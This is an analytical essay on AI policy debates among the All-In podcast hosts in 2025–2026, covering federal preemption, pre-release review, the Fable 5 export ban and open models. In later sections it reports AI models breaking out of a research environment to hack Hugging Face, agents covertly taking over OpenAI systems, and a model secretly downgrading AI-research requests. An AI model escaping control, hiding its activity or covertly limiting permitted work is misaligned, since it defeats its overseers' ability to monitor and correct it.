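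In an episode that All-In (2025) released on November 7, Palihapitiya agreed with Jensen Huang, who had told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, partly because of state regulation in the United States. In a transcript by Cockatoo, Palihapitiya says that his team at 8090 used the programming tool Cursor, and that Cursor had just replaced Anthropic's model with an open Chinese one. He argued that American companies were tying themselves to Chinese technology while they prepared for 50 sets of rules from legislators who didn't understand AI. According to the transcript, he said "Saks knows", so there should be a federal framework "and that should be it".

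State laws probably had little to do with Cursor's choice. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, and Colorado had postponed its law until June 2026. A company can adapt an open model and run it on its own servers, which is reason enough to use one. Palihapitiya's confidence in Sacks was also a poor basis for a lasting transfer of power to Washington, since Sacks left his post less than five months later.

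Calacanis asked Sacks whether there was any good defense of state laws. Sacks conceded that the federal government should leave some areas to the states, but he thought it made no sense for companies to report safety incidents to 50 states. Neither he nor Palihapitiya addressed the most practical argument for the state laws, which was that Congress had passed no comparable safety law. Blocking the state laws would leave developers with no such rules until Congress passed one.

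### The December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework

On November 20, The Information's *Nvidia Bull vs. Bear, White House AI Executive Order* (2025) discussed a draft executive order to block states from regulating AI. Trump signed the final version on December 11.

A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. The order criticized only Colorado's law by name, on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could make models give false answers. Sacks had made the same argument on the podcast.

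The order, which Sacks had pushed for, also required the Commerce Department to consult him on its list and him and Michael Kratsios to draft a proposal for a federal law. The proposal had to leave certain state laws alone, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026, six days before Sacks stepped down as czar. In it, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that placed undue burdens on developers. It also advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, leaving existing agencies to deal with AI in their own fields. This was the single rulebook Palihapitiya had asked for in October, but without the specialist agency he had wanted in 2023.

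### Mythos and the "FDA for AI"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this and other powerful models had "spooked some federal officials". Friedberg and Sacks had pointed out in October that hacking is already a crime, but prosecuting a hacker doesn't undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. If the government saw such a model early, it could help the owners of those systems repair the flaws before an attack.

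By early May the White House was considering a review of new models before release. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared it to the FDA's approval of drugs, a comparison Palihapitiya had used three years earlier. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the administration had previously treated AI as an opportunity to seize, under a "try-first" policy.

The hosts debated it on May 8, with Brad Gerstner as a guest. Palihapitiya said that some form of oversight was coming whichever party held power, because people saw AI making a few winners very rich and did not trust them. He said technology leaders deserved "a D-minus trending to an F".

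Palihapitiya had also called regulation inevitable in 2023, but his reason had changed from the danger of the technology to the industry's reputation. Gerstner had warned of the same problem in November, saying that AI was becoming "deeply unpopular" and that members of Congress were afraid to mention it. Gerstner blamed false stories about job losses and electricity bills, while Sacks blamed three billionaires who, he said, had given more than a billion dollars to groups spreading fear of AI. Palihapitiya put more of the blame on the industry's leaders.

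The public had been uneasy about AI for years, but the White House took up model review within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Distrust may explain why politicians in both parties would support oversight, but it doesn't explain that timing. Palihapitiya's answer was also mainly a forecast. He said that oversight was coming and that the industry had earned it, which is different from arguing that a government agency should approve each model.

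He came closer to a proposal when he asked about know-your-customer checks, which would require AI companies to verify users' identities before giving them access. Sacks agreed in part. Unlike the 2023 sandbox, these checks apply to users, so they could keep a hacking tool from unverified users without delaying its release to everyone else. But a developer can't check who uses an open model once it has been downloaded, so the problem Friedberg raised in 2023 would remain.

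Sacks and Gerstner both opposed requiring approval before a model's release. Sacks cited the March framework as the administration's policy, and it did advise against creating a new regulator. But the White House published the framework before Anthropic announced Mythos, so citing it could not settle whether the new model justified a change in policy.

### What the government did

Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly postponed it after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version in private on June 2.

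The final order invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, while the earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. It creates no licensing or approval requirement, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that companies don't have to share anything about their latest models. CIO Dive reported that agencies had 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a classified process for measuring how well models can hack.

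The calls to Trump probably mattered less than the change from 90 days to 30 suggests. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that sharing was already voluntary in the earlier draft. So the White House had dropped anything like the FDA's power to keep a product off the market before Trump postponed the signing.

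## The dispute with Anthropic and OpenAI since June 2026

Since June 2026, Palihapitiya has mostly argued about AI policy by criticizing the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. He accuses them of using fears about safety and China to hold back open models, which compete with their own products. This round of the argument began with Anthropic's terms for selling a new model, Fable 5.

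### The terms of Fable 5

Anthropic stored customers' Fable 5 prompts for 30 days. It also downgraded some requests for help with AI research without telling the users, though it later made the downgrading visible. On the podcast in June, Palihapitiya called this censorship. He warned about depending on a single supplier and argued that hidden downgrading would let Anthropic favor its business partners. Calacanis defended Anthropic's caution.

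Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it needed to keep prompts to study and stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. An attacker can spread a job over many innocent-looking requests, and a company that deletes each one immediately may never see the pattern. But The Information's *‘Mr. IPO’ on SpaceX’s Historic Listing, Anthropic’s Repelling Data Retention Policy* (2026) reported on June 11 that Microsoft and companies in regulated industries had frozen their plans to adopt Fable over the policy. A company like 8090, which rebuilds other firms' software, may have to send its clients' code to a model, and those clients may not want Anthropic to keep it.

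The hidden downgrading is harder to defend. Caution could justify limiting how much a model helps AI researchers, since speeding up their work could also bring more dangerous models sooner, but it doesn't justify hiding the limit. A researcher who gets a deliberately weak answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work, when an open refusal would have let them try another supplier. Some of these researchers work for Anthropic's competitors, so the limit could serve Anthropic's business as well as safety.

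This evidence did not prove Palihapitiya's suspicion about business partners. Secrecy made favoritism possible, but showing that it happened would have required comparing the answers that partners and ordinary customers got to the same requests.

### The "Fable ban"

On June 12 the government gave customers a bigger reason to worry about relying on Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, now needed export licenses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the rule covered everyone outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer that night.

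The hosts discussed this "Fable ban" for almost half an hour on June 19. Noice's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026) lists the episode's running order. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details and that the jailbreak it knew of amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a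 few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company was judging its own product. Anthropic says the government offered only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little to check. The short duration fits both accounts, since officials may have finished their preparations or decided they had overreacted.

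The ban supports Palihapitiya's warning about dependence better than anything in Anthropic's terms does. Customers lost both models overnight in a dispute they had no part in, while a company running a downloaded open model would have kept it. The Fortune newsletter *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Britain, partly because of the ban, was studying how much it would be harmed by losing access to American models. But a second closed supplier would have offered little protection, because the government could have given it the same order.

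The episode also fits Palihapitiya's 2023 prediction that, without a specialist regulator, agencies would stretch old laws to cover AI. Export controls govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying them to the mere use of a model unprecedented. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Palihapitiya had asked for something similar in 2023, but three months after the ban he accused Anthropic of trying to concentrate power in its own hands.

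### The case for cheaper open models

In July, Palihapitiya argued on the show that people were using warnings about China to protect the frontier labs' investors. He said cheaper open models would benefit the rest of the economy.

The economic half of this is plausible. Any company with suitable computers can run an open model, so suppliers compete and the price tends to fall towards the cost of the computing. The owner of a closed model can charge more, as long as rivals have nothing as good. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and by August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. Those investors had a lot to lose if customers could get similar results for less money. However, if prices fall too far, developers may struggle to pay for training the next model.

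Palihapitiya had sounded more worried about China in November 2025, when he blamed state AI laws for American companies' reliance on open Chinese models. By July 2026 he was blaming the people who gave the warnings. The United States also had fewer alternatives of its own to the Chinese models. Meta had been the best-known American developer of open models, but *Chamath Palihapitiya* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told *The Axios Show* in June that the company had "fumbled" its shot at AI. In the same interview he called the predicted jobs apocalypse a myth, consistent with his dismissal of Amodei's unemployment warning a year earlier.

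There is also a security case for restricting open models that doesn't depend on who profits. Anthropic's plan for Fable was to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult, watch for attacks and shut them down. Nobody can monitor or stop attacks this way when a model runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it.

This case is strongest for models with dangerous capabilities that no open model has yet, and much weaker for the cheaper models that most businesses would use for customer service or routine programming. Attackers would also ignore an American ban on Chinese models, while law-abiding companies would lose access to them. Palihapitiya's economic argument is mostly about everyday use, so he could accept limits on releasing the most dangerous models without giving up much of that argument.

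He also has money at stake. 8090's costs fall when models get cheaper. Groq, which Social Capital backed, sold access to open models running on its chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder in December 2025, and it is unclear what stake Palihapitiya has kept. These interests don't make him wrong about prices, but if he dismisses the labs' warnings because of their investors, others can dismiss his claims because of his investments. He has accepted this kind of criticism of his earlier deals. Constantin reports that he described his incentives as a SPAC sponsor as misaligned.

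### Gavin Baker's remark and Amodei's reply

In mid-August the technology investor Gavin Baker told *All-In* that "multiple people I trust" had relayed a remark by Amodei, to the effect that Anthropic could one day be the world's "only private company". Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the US government, who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called the remark "hubristic". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called Baker's claim "complete and utter nonsense", but Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it directly. Baker was repeating what unnamed people had told him, so his account is poor evidence of what Amodei said or wants.

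Amodei replied to the wider criticism in a long post on X that weekend. He wrote that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for instance by exempting developers with low revenue or low training costs. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. He thought open models only partly solved this, since they need computing power too. He wanted rules that allowed for open models while addressing their particular risks.

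The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small startups. They help less with a large company that releases an open model as capable as Anthropic's. That company would have to follow the same rules, and it couldn't comply if they required a developer to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. Sacks made this point the following week, predicting that safety standards would amount to a ban on open models. Amodei's promise to leave room for open models is hard to judge without knowing which rules he would apply to them.

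Sacks replied to Amodei on X that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He argued that developers would have to wait for approval of their models, and that China would not impose the same delays on its own companies.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied that many regulated industries thrive. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn accepted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but thought food safety laws left the public better off. He also noted that China has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

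Kahn's examples show that safety rules can coexist with competition, but not that pre-release approval would work for AI. A restaurant inspector knows what a safe kitchen looks like, while Sacks had been asking since 2023 what the equivalent test for a model would be. In his 2023 opinion piece, Palihapitiya had made much the same argument as Kahn.

### Transparency and public trust

On August 21, the hosts returned to Amodei's post. The best available account is a machine-made summary, Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), so attributions to individual hosts are less certain than they would be from a recording. Sacks criticized a proposal, supported by Amodei and Altman, for a body modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. He thought it would effectively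 become a government agency and protect the largest labs, as he believed FINRA protected big banks. Sacks had favored self-regulation in 2023, but he meant voluntary safeguards, whereas a FINRA for AI could keep a company's model off the market.

According to the summary, Palihapitiya argued that open models are easier to trust because outsiders can read the text a model produces as it reasons and check its behavior. With a closed model, they have to rely on the company's interpretation. This is a better argument than his speculation about motives. Researchers can run the same test repeatedly on a downloaded model, knowing that nobody has changed it in between. Users of Fable had no such assurance while Anthropic was downgrading some requests without telling them.

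But transparency has limits as a form of safety. A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. And if researchers discover that an open model is good at breaking into hospital computers, publishing the result doesn't stop anyone from using the model to do so.

Palihapitiya and Calacanis also discussed the backlash against data centers, which had led governors in Texas and Pennsylvania to restrict construction. They thought voters objected mainly because the wealth seemed to go to a small elite. Palihapitiya said that Silicon Valley had given up its idealism to accumulate wealth, and complained that Altman wrote utopian manifestos while ignoring people's immediate hardships. He had his own reason to care about the backlash, since he has described on air his interest in land for an Arizona data center. Such land can earn money whether the computers run open or closed models,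 but only if local officials allow construction.

Despite their dispute, Palihapitiya and Amodei held similar views on why the public had turned against AI. Baker had blamed Amodei's warnings. Amodei replied that the industry had "a crisis of trust" and had not yet delivered on its big promises, a failing he said was "totally on us". Palihapitiya had given technology leaders a D-minus for similar reasons in May.

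### OpenAI's runaway agents

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks in response. The incident weakened one of Sacks's August 21 complaints, that Anthropic had engineered a study with more than 200 prompts to produce alarming behavior. A contrived test can exaggerate how often a model misbehaves, but OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company intending it.

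On August 30, Palihapitiya responded to an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about other events at OpenAI. Patel described three successive "secret AI civilizations" that had formed there over three months, the last of which took over part of the company's systems without its staff knowing. In a post headed "BUYER BEWARE", which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026), Palihapitiya called the article "extremely meticulous". He predicted that it would start the second phase of a campaign to shut down open models, in which people would say that if the labs couldn't control their closed models, letting open ones spread would be far worse.

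He did not dispute Patel's facts or explain what was wrong with the argument he expected. That argument is serious because OpenAI could switch off its own agents, but nobody could do that for copies running on thousands of other people's computers. He could have strengthened his case by pointing out that OpenAI's agents went unnoticed inside one of the best-funded labs in the world, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that anyone is in control of it. That supports closer outside scrutiny of the labs, but it doesn't solve the problem of recalling an open model.

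### Proposals to slow AI development

The hosts had already discussed slowing AI on July 31, when they covered "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. Sacks suspected five motives behind it. The letter asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown now. If AI research speeds up suddenly, there may be no time to develop such tools afterwards. But somebody would have to control them, and people who distrust the labs or the government have reason to ask who that would be.

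According to the Shortform summary, Friedberg said on August 21 that traditional oversight will be obsolete once AI can improve itself without human help. He argued that a lab would then need only chips, power and an internet connection, so strict American rules could drive it abroad, and the United States would lose both its expertise and any power to supervise it. This is a version of his 2023 argument that software can run anywhere. It is weaker for a frontier lab than for a lone hacker with a single server, because a huge data center is hard to hide or move, and the government can restrict exports of the chips inside.

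On September 12, Palihapitiya made his own accusation in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). He quoted Amodei's call to slow the improvement of AI models and said it amounted to arguing for an end to open models and for giving Anthropic "enormous technological and economic power". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want investors to think its position was secure.

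His conclusion doesn't follow from a slowdown alone, because open models would catch up if Anthropic and the other leading labs slowed down and the developers of open models didn't. Anthropic would gain most if the limits also slowed the developers behind it and so preserved its lead, as Palihapitiya seems to have assumed they would. Amodei had said a month earlier that he wanted to leave room for open models, but a slowdown that exempted them might not last long, because the leading labs would be giving up their lead.

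### From the White House accord to December

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump said that AI leaders "have to self-police", according to an Associated Press headline carried by Fortune. The accord was one of the subjects of the October 2 *All-In* episode, according to Summify's episode list. Palihapitiya's position on the accord is unclear, as is his view of OpenAI's November 30 proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. However, his September complaint would apply to any limit that also covered open models.

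He was less suspicious of a warning from Anthropic in December. *Anthropic's AI Finds a Theoretical Weakness in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Palihapitiya, 2026), a newsletter article of December 6, describes how unreleased Claude models found a faster way to attack two new encryption standards, which technology companies and the US government are adopting to protect data from future quantum computers. He explains that the method helps only with extremely large versions of the underlying math problems and does not break the standards at the key sizes in use today. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, federal agencies said that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, and told the industry to upgrade quickly. By December 3, Bitcoin had fallen about 13 percent.

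Palihapitiya did not accuse Anthropic of scaremongering or mention its investors. One reason may be that mathematicians can check an attack on an encryption standard, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of mass unemployment. The news also fit a view he already held, since he had said in October that Bitcoin needed quantum-resistant cryptography.

The discovery bears on Palihapitiya's case for open models, though he didn't mention that case when he described the discovery. Anthropic found the method with models it had not released, so companies had some time to prepare before outsiders could use those models to look for more weaknesses. They may need a lot of time. Palihapitiya reported that replacing every system on the internet could take years, and that the internet company Cloudflare had moved its own deadline for switching to the new encryption from 2029 to 2027.
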